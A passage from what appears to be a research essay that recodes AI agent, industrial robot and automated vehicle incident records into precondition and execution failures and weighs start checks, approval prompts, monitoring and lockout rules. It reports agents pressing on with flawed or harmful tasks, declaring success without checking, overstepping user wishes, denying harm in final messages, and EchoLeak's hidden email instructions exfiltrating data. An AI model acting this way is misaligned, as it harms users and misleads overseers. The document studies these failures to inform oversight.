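The recoded share of precondition failures on GitHub is therefore between zero and 17%. It could be higher if some jobs began when a service they needed was already down, which the stage labels don't show. The same rule gives up to 176 of 397, or 44%, for the research papers. Researchers write more about the weaknesses of models than developers do, who tend to report tools that have just broken. Li and colleagues warn that neither collection shows how common each kind of failure is in practice.

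### Missing information and tool errors

At the step level, the result depends on how the coder treats missing information and broken tools. Missing information is an unmet precondition of the step that needs it, so if an agent sends a parcel to a guessed address, that is a precondition failure.

The rule for the public incidents also applies to tool errors. If the agent garbles a correct command, that is an execution failure; if it sends a well-formed command to the wrong target, that is a precondition failure. If the request is valid but the service is down, the cause is external. Li and colleagues classified 178 GitHub records as tool misuse, which probably includes both garbled commands and wrong targets.

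They attribute 568 of the GitHub records to conditions outside the agent. Of these, 65 involve badly formatted input, which is better treated as an unmet precondition. Another 315 involve a failed outside tool or service, and a strict coder could argue that a working service is a precondition of calling it:

```
external cause: 568 - 65                             = 503 of 1,196 = 42%
if failed services count as preconditions: 503 - 315 = 188 of 1,196 = 16%
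```

That decision alone changes the category of 26% of the records. The public catalogue of LLM agent incidents excludes external causes, so it has no counterpart even to the lower figure.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) look more closely at individual steps. They ran agents in five simulated settings, including an airline, a shop and a medical records system. They divided each job into subtasks and identified the first one that failed in each of 142 failed runs. Their counts for GPT-4.1 cover 53 runs.

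| What went wrong first | Runs | Recoded as |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of its position, such as the current folder | 3 | Precondition failure |
| Broke a rule of the setting, or wrongly refused an allowed action | 4 | Mostly precondition failure |
| Did not find all the data it needed | 13 | Depends on the step |
| Made a mistake with data it had | 14 | Depends on the step |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 7 | Execution failure |
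| Ran out of turns or text allowance | 12 | Execution failure |

The 13 runs with missing data can be classified as execution failures or precondition failures, depending on which step is examined. The medical system returned only part of a patient's history unless the agent asked for more, and agents often went ahead with what they had. The search was an execution failure because the agent was allowed to search but did so incompletely. The next step required a full history, so it had an unmet precondition.

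Mistakes with available data work the same way. An agent that compares flight prices incorrectly has made an execution error. If it then books a flight it mistakenly believes is the cheapest, the booking has a false precondition.

```
position (3) + rules (4)                 =  7 of 53 = 13%
+ steps that used missing data (13)      = 20 of 53 = 38%
+ steps that used a wrong result (14)    = 34 of 53 = 64%
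```

The recoded share of precondition failures in the same 53 runs is therefore 13% if each run is classified by the step where the error arose, and 64% if it is classified by the step that acted on the error. The 13% would drop slightly if some of the four rule cases were wrongful refusals.

Song and colleagues also changed the simulated settings, for example by having the medical system state how many records the agent had not yet retrieved. Missing-data failures in the medical runs fell from ten to none, but four runs then failed because the agents, now reading much more, used up their allowance. The drop supports the view that missing information caused the original failures, while the new failures show that removing one cause can expose another.

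In *Claw-Eval* (2026), agents chose the wrong tool in only 2.5% of failures on general tasks. Most failures came from the values agents passed to a tool or from what they did with its results, and their classification is the most open to dispute. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, still failed about a quarter of the general tasks in at least one of three attempts.

### Why MAST's symptoms cannot be recoded

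*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of agent failures. MAST has 14 failure modes and draws on more than 1,600 runs of seven systems. The modes include repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification, and "incorrect verification", which means approving a wrong result.

Most of these failure modes describe symptoms. When Wang, Wen and colleagues applied them to their own runs, they found incorrect verification in 44. Of those failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled handover, four with a misread observation and two with a faulty task description. Recoding the 44 as a block would group failures with very different origins.

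A run can also have several failure modes, so shares calculated over all labels give more weight to runs with more modes. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in computer systems. Failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash had 2.6 modes on average and those by GPT-OSS-120B had 5.3, so a failed run by GPT-OSS-120B would count about twice as much on average. Repeated steps, one of the modes, don't necessarily indicate failure, since they appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs.

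Their main finding can still be coded case by case. Incorrect verification, in which agents declared success without checking, was the strongest predictor of failure across all three models. Closing an investigation is a step that someone could refuse, and its precondition is that the fault has been found. Closing it too soon is therefore a precondition failure at the step level and an execution failure at the task level. It is less clear how much damage this does, because Sebin and colleagues also list incorrect verification among the flaws from which agents can recover.

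### Failures that stayed hidden in daily use

Test runs end when the agent gives an answer, but an assistant in daily use can keep failing for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu had built around OpenClaw. In each, the automated checks detected no problem. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70% of cases someone discovered them by reading the assistant's output.

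Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

- one came from a quirk of the computer's environment;
- four came from false assumptions in the design;
- in five, the software lost or diluted an error message;
- in four, the system turned bad input into a plausible falsehood;
- eight came from a forgotten operating step or a diagnostic tool that could not see the problem.

None of these classes can be recoded as a whole, because an incident in any of them could be either a precondition failure or an execution failure. The accounts of single incidents are more helpful. In one, a fault filled a store of notes with error messages. A language model meant to find themes in the notes wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the user. This was a precondition failure, because the model summarised what it received but the store didn't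 contain the notes it was supposed to.

In another incident, the assistant saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which the software reserved for its own use. Any text in that file switched on a special mode, and for 13 hours every message from the user got an empty reply. Saving the notes there was a precondition failure, because the file was not free to use. In a third incident, a new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, which doesn't fit either kind of failure.

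None of this would have made the news, although the user did receive false reports and silence. The numbers are weak evidence about other systems because Wu ran the assistant himself and classified its failures with help from Claude, without an independent coder. He also examined whether the audit in place beforehand could have caught 15 of the incidents, and found that it would not have fully prevented any of them.

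### Whether agents notice that a task should not start

Studies of failed runs seldom include tasks that the agent should have declined. *Just Do It!?* presents BLIND-ACT, a test made up entirely of such tasks. Its 90 tasks run on a simulated desktop computer, and each has a problem that a careful person would notice before finishing, and often before starting.

| Problem (30 tasks each) | Example | Agent meant to go ahead | Agent did it |
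|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | Post a file's contents as a comment, when the file contains a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous request | Run the script that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the wrong one deletes the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Create a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |

Averaged across nine models, agents intended to proceed in 80.8% of tasks and carried out the undesirable action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 intended to proceed least often, in 63.3% of tasks, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. A language model graded the runs and agreed with human graders on about 94% of judgments in a sample, but the sample came entirely from GPT-4.1.

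Caution explains only part of the gap between the two averages. Llama-3.2-11B set out to do 88.8% of the tasks but completed only 17.7%, because it was not very good at using a computer. Nearly half of the contradictory or impossible tasks can't be completed by anyone. Agents sometimes did harm even when they failed the task. Some that couldn't create the huge partition through the desktop tried system commands instead, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start.

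Every task in BLIND-ACT has a deliberate flaw, so the 80.8% measures how often agents go ahead regardless, not how often real users request flawed tasks. It therefore can't be compared with the share of precondition failures in incident records. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do better. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and also measures how often they refuse harmless requests. BLIND-ACT doesn't measure this, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

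### What a clash with the public incidents would mean

The three collections are consistent at the task level. Precondition failures make up 14% of the 95 failed runs, at most about 17% of the GitHub records and at most 14% of the public incidents. Agents in all three mostly started on reasonable tasks.

At the step level, however, the share is 71% to 85% for the public incidents and 13% to 64% for GPT-4.1's runs in *Aegis*. Much of this gap probably comes from which step is coded. Someone coding an incident starts from the command that did the damage, while Song and colleagues looked for the first thing to go wrong. Coding their runs by the later step brings the share close to the public range.

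If a gap remained after both groups used the same step, it would have two main explanations. Precondition failures may be more dangerous, since an agent that deletes the wrong database does more damage than one that miscalculates an average. Incident records would then be the better guide to preventing harm, and logs to getting agents to finish their work. Alternatively, execution failures may do just as much harm but go unreported. An organisation that learned only from published incidents would then put too little effort into watching actions as they run.

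To decide between these explanations, researchers would need logs from agents working on live systems, with a record of the harm done in each run. The logs would have to include successful runs, because an agent can finish its task and still do damage. Wu's study of the assistant comes closest, but its 22 incidents include only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

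## The shares side by side, and how far to trust them

Every share in this table comes from recoding categories that other people drew up for another purpose. "Undetermined" covers incidents that could not be placed in the recoded categories, and a dash means that no figure can be derived from the record. None of the records has a separate count of lapsed conditions, so any such cases are included in the other columns. Some rows add up to 99% or 101% because of rounding.

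| System | Record | Cases | Level | Precondition | Execution | External | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agents | Wang and colleagues, harm in the wild | 72 | Step | 71–85% | – | Excluded | 15–29% |
| LLM agents | The same incidents | 72 | Task | 0–14% | 86–100% | Excluded | – |
| Industrial robots | Layne, US deaths | 41 | Step | 37–59% | – | 0–22% | 20–63% |
| Industrial robots | Lee and colleagues, Korean accidents | 369 | Step | 44–51% | About 7% | – | 41–49% |
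| Industrial robots | Suresh and colleagues, Ohio claims | 1,076 | Step | – | – | 31–50% | 50–69% |
| Automated vehicles | Wiacek, US crash reports (light vehicles only) | 1,437 of 1,493 | Step | – | – | 63–87% | 13–37% |
| Automated vehicles | Waymo recalls | 8 | Step | 50–88% | 13% | None | 0–38% |
| Automated vehicles | The same recalls | 8 | Task | 0–38% | 63–100% | None | – |
| Logged agent runs | Song and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 53 | Step | 13–64% | 36–87% | – | – |
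| Logged agent runs | Wang, Wen and colleagues | 95 | Task | 14% | Most of the rest | A few | – |
| Logged agent runs | Li and colleagues, GitHub records | 1,196 | Task | 0–17% | – | 16–42% | 41–84% |

Less likely readings give shares outside these ranges. The Korean share could be as low as 4% if only the robot's own movements count as actions, or as high as 93% if every unclear accident was a precondition failure. The share for agents drops from 71% to 39% if all the wrong-target incidents were execution failures. No robot record has enough detail to calculate a task-level share.

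### Which comparisons are fair

The safest comparison is between two rows that cover the same incidents. For the 72 agent incidents, the step-level and task-level rows differ only in the unit, so the change of unit must explain the whole drop in the share of precondition failures. The share drops in the same way for the Waymo recalls, but eight recalls add little evidence.

Comparing different kinds of system is much riskier because the sources select incidents differently. Layne's count of deaths leaves out workers who survived, mandatory crash reports can cover damage as minor as a scraped bumper, and a catalogue built from news stories and post-mortems includes only incidents that somebody thought worth publishing. The 71% for agents and the 44% for Korean robots therefore don't show that agents start wrongly more often than robots.

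IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by US car insurers, had this problem when it tried to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. It excluded 25% of the unique crash records it examined because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the rest to be milder than the crashes people typically report to the police. Only about one record in six (0.75 × 0.22) was therefore of a crash at least as severe as those. The external share of 63% to 87% probably describes mostly minor crashes and may not hold for serious ones.

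A catalogue's sources can create a pattern that looks like a finding. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events. In 336 of them a generative AI system acted, and 24% of those involved real harm. The rest were mostly weaknesses that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated. The share involving real harm rises to 31% without the website that supplied the most records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

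The share of records with real harm also rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but this may reflect the kinds of records collected rather than an effect of autonomy. Disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely have victims, make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 records of fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their data can't show an effect of autonomy. Two catalogues could likewise differ in their share of precondition failures because they contain different kinds of records.

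### If precondition failures are easier to report

Some of these biases can be put into numbers. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,300 agent incidents happen in a year, of which 700 are precondition failures and 600 are not. People report 10% of the precondition failures, because a deleted database is hard to miss, but only 5% of the others. A catalogue of the reports then contains 70 precondition failures and 30 other incidents. Its share is 70%, while the true share is 700 of 1,300, or about 54%. Someone who knew only the 70% and the reporting ratio of two could recover the true figure:

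```
true share = (0.70 / 2) / (0.70 / 2 + 0.30) = 0.35 / 0.65 = 54%
```

The same arithmetic shows how strong reporting bias would have to be to erase the majority of precondition failures among the agent incidents. At the 71% end of the agent range, 51 incidents are precondition failures and 21 are not. The true share would be only half if people were about 2.4 times as likely to report a precondition failure as any other incident. At the 85% end, where the split is 61 to 11, they would have to be about 5.5 times as likely.

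Nobody seems to have measured the real ratio. A ratio of 2.4 is quite plausible, because developers rarely report faulty code that took ten minutes to fix. A ratio of 5.5 is harder to believe, but it can't be ruled out from the records.

### If coders put incidents in the wrong category

Now suppose that people report everything equally but coders make mistakes. In this second invented example, coders recognise 85% of precondition failures and wrongly give that label to 20% of the other incidents. They again find 70%:

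```
0.70       = 0.85 × true share + 0.20 × (1 - true share)
true share = (0.70 - 0.20) / (0.85 - 0.20) = 77%
```

The true share of precondition failures is higher than the observed share because the coders miss more of them than they wrongly add. In 100 incidents, they miss about 12 of the 77 precondition failures and wrongly add about 5. If they mislabelled 40% of the incidents without a precondition failure, instead of 20%, the true share would be 67%, which is below the observed share. Whether the correction raises or lowers the share therefore depends on both error rates.

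We can't get those rates from kappa, because it measures how well coders agree with each other, not whether they are correct. Measuring the rates would require a set of incidents whose causes investigators had already established from complete logs.

Both problems probably occur together. Incidents are coded after they are reported, so the coding errors have to be corrected first. That gives a share of 77% among reported incidents, which the correction for reporting then lowers to 62.5%. Applying the corrections in the reverse order wrongly gives 52%. An observed share of 70% is therefore compatible with true shares from about 54% to 77%, under assumptions that are not extreme.

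### Actions that went well

Even a perfectly corrected share would not be a rate, because none of the incident records include the actions that ended well. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. IIHS asked the agency to collect monthly mileage by location. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a count of all their deletions, payments and messages.

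Without that count, a high share of precondition failures could mean either that actions started wrongly are very dangerous, or that agents start many actions wrongly and most do no harm. The controlled replications come closest to providing a rate, but the researchers placed the hazards themselves, so the results don't show how often agents encounter hazards in ordinary work.

Successful checks also rarely appear in the record because, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report controls that hold. If a lock keeps a robot still while somebody is inside its fence, there is no accident to record. A low share of precondition failures could therefore mean that start checks are working well, not that wrong starts are a small danger. Factories have had lockout rules for decades and agents have very few such rules, which might explain part of the gap between the robot and agent rows.

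NHTSA could have filled some of this gap by asking companies to report near misses and successful automated interventions. It declined because of the extra work for companies, as it explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its response to public comments on the crash-reporting order. The agency also said it had designed the $1,000 damage threshold to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one.

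State licensing and registration officials object to that filter. In AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), they argue that a car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect, even if another driver started the collision, and that minor collisions may be the earliest sign of one. NHTSA replied that the more severe crashes of this type remain reportable. If the officials are right, some crashes that the table counts as external are execution failures, because the car should have avoided them and didn't.

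### Hindsight, and finding what one looks for

A coder who knows that a database is gone can easily see that somebody should have checked the target, but this is much harder to see beforehand, when the target is one of many things that might be wrong. Reiman and Rollenhagen name hindsight bias as one reason even major accidents often don't overturn a theory of safety, since people can explain an accident afterwards to fit the theory.

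Hindsight probably raises the share of precondition failures. Nobody can list every condition that an action requires, so a coder who works backwards from the harm will usually find one that was unmet. In a fairer test, coders would read each record only up to the moment the action began, with records of uneventful actions mixed in, and decide whether the action should have started. Wang and colleagues' labellers instead worked from summaries of what had gone wrong.

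The causes investigators find also depend on their method. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, studied eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators found reflected those assumptions. Those causes then typically became the list of things to fix.

An inspector with a lockout checklist will notice a missing lock before a brief fault in the controller. Wang and colleagues' list of root causes similarly favors precondition failures, since only two of its nine labels clearly describe poor execution. The six questions used for the recoding do too, because they cover preconditions early and leave execution failure as whatever remains. A second coder could first check whether the action was carried out properly, and the difference between the two totals would show how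 much the order matters.

The available remedies can also influence the diagnosis. Lundberg (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, starts from earlier research that identified cognitive and political biases in moving from causes to remedies. If a software company can add an approval button in a week but would need a year to make its agent more reliable, it has some reason to attribute an incident to a missing approval.

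### Accounts from the company or the agent involved

Many records rely on accounts from whoever was responsible. NHTSA publishes crash reports largely as companies submit them, and a company must file whether or not it has verified the facts. Companies also don't have to report crashes they never hear about. Consumer Reports points out that Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate its driver-assistance system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. The group wanted any company that can monitor its vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its existing definition of when a company has notice of a crash, and stressed that it covers information from any source.

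An agent's own account of an incident is even less reliable. In the replications, GPT-5.6-luna's final message omitted or denied the harm in 18 of 49 harmful sessions. A coder who believed an agent's false statement that the user had approved a command could record a precondition failure as an execution failure.

Careful cataloguing reduces this problem but does not remove it. Kumar and colleagues required a supporting quotation for every record, but they acknowledge that a quotation shows only that a source made a claim. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

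### What Ezell and colleagues would put in a report

Better reports would do more for the split than better corrections. Ezell and colleagues approach the problem from the causes, which they arrange in a chain with three parts:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the program that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. For example, a customer-service agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests keeps it from seeing the customer's orders.
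- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

The example given for the cognitive errors is a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook part of the existing program, or fail to understand that a subscription means billing people repeatedly. It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling.

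These categories describe why an agent went wrong, but they don't separate precondition failures from execution failures. An agent that overlooks a file may then delete the wrong folder (a precondition failure) or write a faulty program in the right folder (an execution failure). Even the "action execution" category includes cases in which the agent did nothing.

Classifying an incident as a precondition or execution failure can require fewer facts than explaining it fully. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed. An engineer repairing Copilot would need to know which happened, but someone classifying an attack that harmed a real user would not, because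 the user had given no permission in either case.

They recommend that a public report name the exact model and the tools involved, describe what those tools could do, and include activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. They also recommend that developers keep fuller material for investigators, such as complete logs with timestamps, how the agent got access to each tool, and each tool's state before, during and after use. The state before use is the most useful for deciding whether a precondition was met, but under this plan an outside coder might never see it.

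### Four fields that would be enough

Four fields would let an outsider code most incidents. The PocketOS deletion shows how they would work:

| Field | PocketOS | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The action as the system issued it | Delete a storage volume | Which step to classify |
| The state of the target just before | The volume held live data and backups | Whether the facts were right |
| The permission and operating limits in force | Routine work in staging, with no request to delete | Whether the action was allowed and the setting suitable |
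| The time from start to harm, and any change in between | Nine seconds, no known change | Whether a condition lapsed, and whether monitoring had time to act |

A fifth field, recording any check made before the action and the result of that check, would help in judging safeguards. It would have distinguished the Waymo car whose remote worker answered a question wrongly from cars that sent no question to a remote worker.

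Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) come closest to these fields in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which lists what a report should contain when an attack compromises an agent. They drew up the list with input from 23 experts, and they write that no security reporting standard for agents exists yet. The list includes the exact tools the agent used, with the inputs and responses, and all the data it read or changed. It also separates the autonomy the design allowed from the autonomy the agent exercised.

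On permission, Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the agent's identity, its login tokens and the chain of people or agents that delegated the task. Those fields show what the agent was able to do, which is not always what it was allowed to do. The user's instruction would be in the message history, if the public version included it. The list has no separate field for the time between start and harm.

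| Scheme | Status | Action | State before | Permission and limits | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | Proposal | Yes | Kept for investigators | Partly | From timestamps |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Proposal | Yes | Partly | Partly | No separate field |
| Kumar and colleagues | Catalogue | Partly | No | Too few sources state it | No |
| NHTSA's order | In force | Movement before the crash | Partly | Design limits only, at the time of the crash | No |

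Adding a field to a registry is not enough if the sources lack the information to fill it. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the agent's access to tools, but the entry is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources don't report whether a safeguard worked.

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and companies must keep them for at least six months. But according to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory. They add that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

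NHTSA's form already includes a question about the operational design domain, but it is so obscure that AAMVA asked the agency to add one. IIHS asked NHTSA to collect the level of automation in use immediately before the impact, because the 30-second rule also covers crashes that happened after a person had taken over. NHTSA left the order unchanged but plans to make it a permanent regulation, and both requests could be reconsidered in a public consultation on that regulation.

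None of the four schemes therefore collects everything the split needs, and the only one in force covers vehicles. Privacy is an obstacle, since a full log may contain customers' data or a company's secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text. Such categories would suit the permission field fairly well, because a coder mainly needs to know whether somebody with authority had allowed the action, forbidden it or never mentioned it.

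## What the split implies for oversight

If most harm begins with an unmet precondition, the obvious policy is to put most safety effort into checks made before an action begins. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Most harm comes from precondition failures.
2. Start checks catch precondition failures.
3. Most safety effort should therefore go to start checks.

The first premise, that most incidents are precondition failures, fits LLM agents at the step level, where such failures make up 71% to 85% of real-world incidents. It is doubtful for robots and has little support in crash reports for automated vehicles. The second premise describes which failures start checks could catch, but not how often they do. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that an hour or a dollar spent on start checks prevents more harm than the same amount spent on anything else, which the share of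 precondition failures can't establish.

*Why the Issue Is Loss Reduction Rather than Only Crash Prevention* (1970) argued that priorities for reducing road losses need not follow the ranking of causes. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon judged safety measures by their cost and their effect on injuries. Pasteurisation, for example, makes milk safer even if nobody knows which germs are in it. For an industrial machine, he listed measures that act before an accident (a shield over the moving parts), during it (a shutoff that triggers when the machine catches someone) and afterwards (an emergency release for a trapped hand). A factory where nearly every accident starts with someone reaching past the shield might still save more hands by installing a good shutoff.

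### One hundred invented harms

Suppose a hypothetical organisation suffers 100 harms a year, 70 of them precondition failures. It can fund either a start check that stops half of the precondition failures, preventing 35 harms, or monitoring that stops 40% of all harms, preventing 40. If the harms happen too fast, monitoring prevents only 10.

```
start check:             50% of 70  = 35 prevented
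monitoring:              40% of 100 = 40 prevented
monitoring, fast harm:   10% of 100 = 10 prevented
```

Monitoring prevents more harm than the start check in the first comparison and much less in the second, although the share of precondition failures is 70% in both. At that share, if the start check catches a fraction c of precondition failures and monitoring stops a fraction m of all failures, monitoring prevents more harm whenever m is greater than 0.7 × c.

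Severity can also change which measure is better. If a precondition failure costs $1,000 on average and any other harm costs $5,000, the 100 harms cost $220,000. The start check then saves $35,000, and monitoring saves $88,000, or $22,000 if the harm happens quickly. If precondition failures did the most damage instead, that would favour the start check.

The staff time lost to false stops can also change which safeguard is the better choice. Suppose the start check interrupts staff 2,000 times a year for half a minute each, about 17 hours in all, while monitoring raises 50 false alarms that each take half an hour to investigate, or 25 hours. The start check then prevents about 2.1 harms per hour of staff time and monitoring prevents 1.6, so the start check uses staff time better even though it prevents fewer harms overall.

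An organisation that can afford both the start check and monitoring should expect to prevent fewer than 75 harms, because the two will sometimes catch the same incident. If their misses are independent, the start check prevents 35 harms and monitoring prevents 40% of the remaining 65, for a total of 61. If both rely on the same faulty record, the total will be lower.

### Approving what an agent does

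The best evidence on start checks for LLM agents comes from the replications. Wang and colleagues ran five models with defences taken from incident reports and vendors' fixes.

| Defence | Harmful sessions: lowest and highest among the five models |
|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 0 of 39 to 11 of 39 |
| Checks on tools, such as limited credentials and spending caps | 3 of 144 to 7 of 144 |
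| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 27 for every model |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 for every model, in 27 to 33 sessions each |

No harm occurred with confirmation, but with only 27 sessions per model, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 12%. The test of confirmation was also easier than the others. When the researchers altered the scenarios to put more strain on the tool checks, harm rose to between 10% and 43% of sessions, depending on the model. They did not run a similar test on confirmation.

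Task completion with confirmation varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, against 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence, probably because it stopped to wait or because the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models finished 63% to 81% of tasks with confirmation and 51% to 66% without. These two ranges pool different replications, so they aren't evidence that confirmation helps agents finish, but confirmation doesn't inevitably lead to a heavy loss of work.

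The larger problem is that the simulated user never got tired and approved only actions the task had asked for. Real people are less strict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

If 97% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and partway through each session one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

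Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own data would probably do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline with longer sessions, because the stakes were low from the start.

Applied to the 70 invented precondition failures, these catch rates give very different results:

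```
people approving:    13.6% of 70 = 10 prevented
automated check:     89% of 70   = 62 prevented
```

Monitoring that stops only a tenth of all harm does about as well as the weaker check. The difference between the two catch rates matters more than any plausible correction to the 70% figure.

The automated check did slightly worse on real cases. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its quick first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. If an agent took 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones, the quick stage alone would stop about one more dangerous action than the full check, but it would also block 810 more harmless ones.

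In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. A request to clean up some proposed code changes, for instance, doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The check also had limited ability to test facts, because it received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the outputs of the agent's tools. Anthropic withheld those outputs so that text planted in them couldn't influence the decision. It has since given the check some facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

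Users apparently pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts, though some of those rejections surely concern taste rather than danger. Most agent incidents began with a reasonable task, so reviewing a plan helps only if the plan mentions the dangerous step. Anthropic, the company with the strongest case for automated approval, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

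### Locks and interlocks on robots

Haddon prioritized measures that work without anyone's continued cooperation. Approval prompts do not meet that criterion, and neither does lockout/tagout, because a worker has to fit the lock every time.

OSHA expected its 1989 lockout rule to prevent 85% of deaths from uncontrolled energy. A later OSHA review credited the rule with cutting such deaths by 20% to 55% in car and steel plants, according to EHS Today's *Groups*. *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2007) found serious weaknesses in those figures, which came from trade unions. The car data covered only the years after the rule, and the steel data gave lockout-related deaths only as a proportion of all deaths.

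Their own study compared machinery deaths in manufacturing with machinery deaths in construction, which the rule did not cover. From 1990 to 2001 the death rate fell by 4.59% a year in manufacturing and 4.53% in construction. After adjusting for changes in the economy and the workforce, they found no evidence that the rule had reduced deaths relative to other safety trends. The study could have missed a modest benefit, since it had only a 50% to 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as OSHA had predicted. It also counted all machinery deaths, because no cause-of-death code identifies the ones that lockout could have prevented.

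One explanation is that some employers used lockout before the rule and others ignored it afterwards. The same group's reading of 592 fatal incidents from 1984 to 1997 fits this. In *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (2008), they classified each incident by what had happened to the lockout:

| Lockout | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Definitely not attempted | 348 (59%) |
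| Probably not attempted | 55 (9%) |
| Attempted, but failed through human error | 31 (5%) |
| Procedures used, but a mechanical failure occurred | 7 (1%) |
| Unclear | 151 (26%) |

Workers had definitely not attempted lockout in 59.6% of incidents before the rule took effect and in 57.2% afterwards. The seven mechanical failures suggest that employers would gain more by getting workers to use locks than by buying better ones. If workers use a lock on half of their jobs, it prevents only about half of the deaths it could, even if it works 99% of the time. The seven failures don't prove that locks nearly always work, however, because the sample leaves out every repair that ended safely.

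Lockout use is low partly because of a long dispute over when it applies. In an interview for *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015), Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director of General Motors, estimated that about 95% of repairs after a breakdown need the power on at some point. Programming a robot, for example, requires power.

Taubitz also described an injury in a robot cell where an interlock cut all the power inside when the gate was opened, including the power to a gauge that the operator had to set. A maintenance worker had disabled the interlock, and when she went in, the robot started, though she was not seriously hurt. The interlock had made a legitimate job impossible, so the factory had a strong reason to do without it. False stops can therefore reduce the catch rate as well as waste time.

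US law on when employers must use lockout is also unsettled. In 1996 an appeals court decided that General Motors did not need lockout where automated controls ruled out an unexpected start. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, most decisions of the commission that reviews OSHA cases have since followed that reading. OSHA once proposed deleting the word "unexpected" from its rule, which would have made it harder for employers to rely on automated controls. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that OSHA asked for evidence about such controls and about robots in 2019, and later planned to propose a modernised rule by November 2026.

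The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) wants employers to be free to choose any method shown to reduce the risk as much as a lock would, according to 3E, which reports on workplace regulation. Melissa Peters, an employment lawyer, told Congress that scanners and monitored stops can make a machine safe faster and more reliably than a worker following manual steps. She also said that many serious incidents happen during quick jobs such as clearing a jam, when workers feel pressure not to shut everything down. Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has handled hundreds of workplace deaths, agrees that the rule is out of date but is warier of software. She recalled an electrician who nearly died when equipment came back on after two companies misunderstood a computer-based shutdown.

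Peters's argument is plausible because workers in the fatal cases had rarely tried to lock anything. Supporters would need injury rates for the same jobs under both methods to establish it, including when the automated controls fail.

### Limits on where a vehicle can switch on

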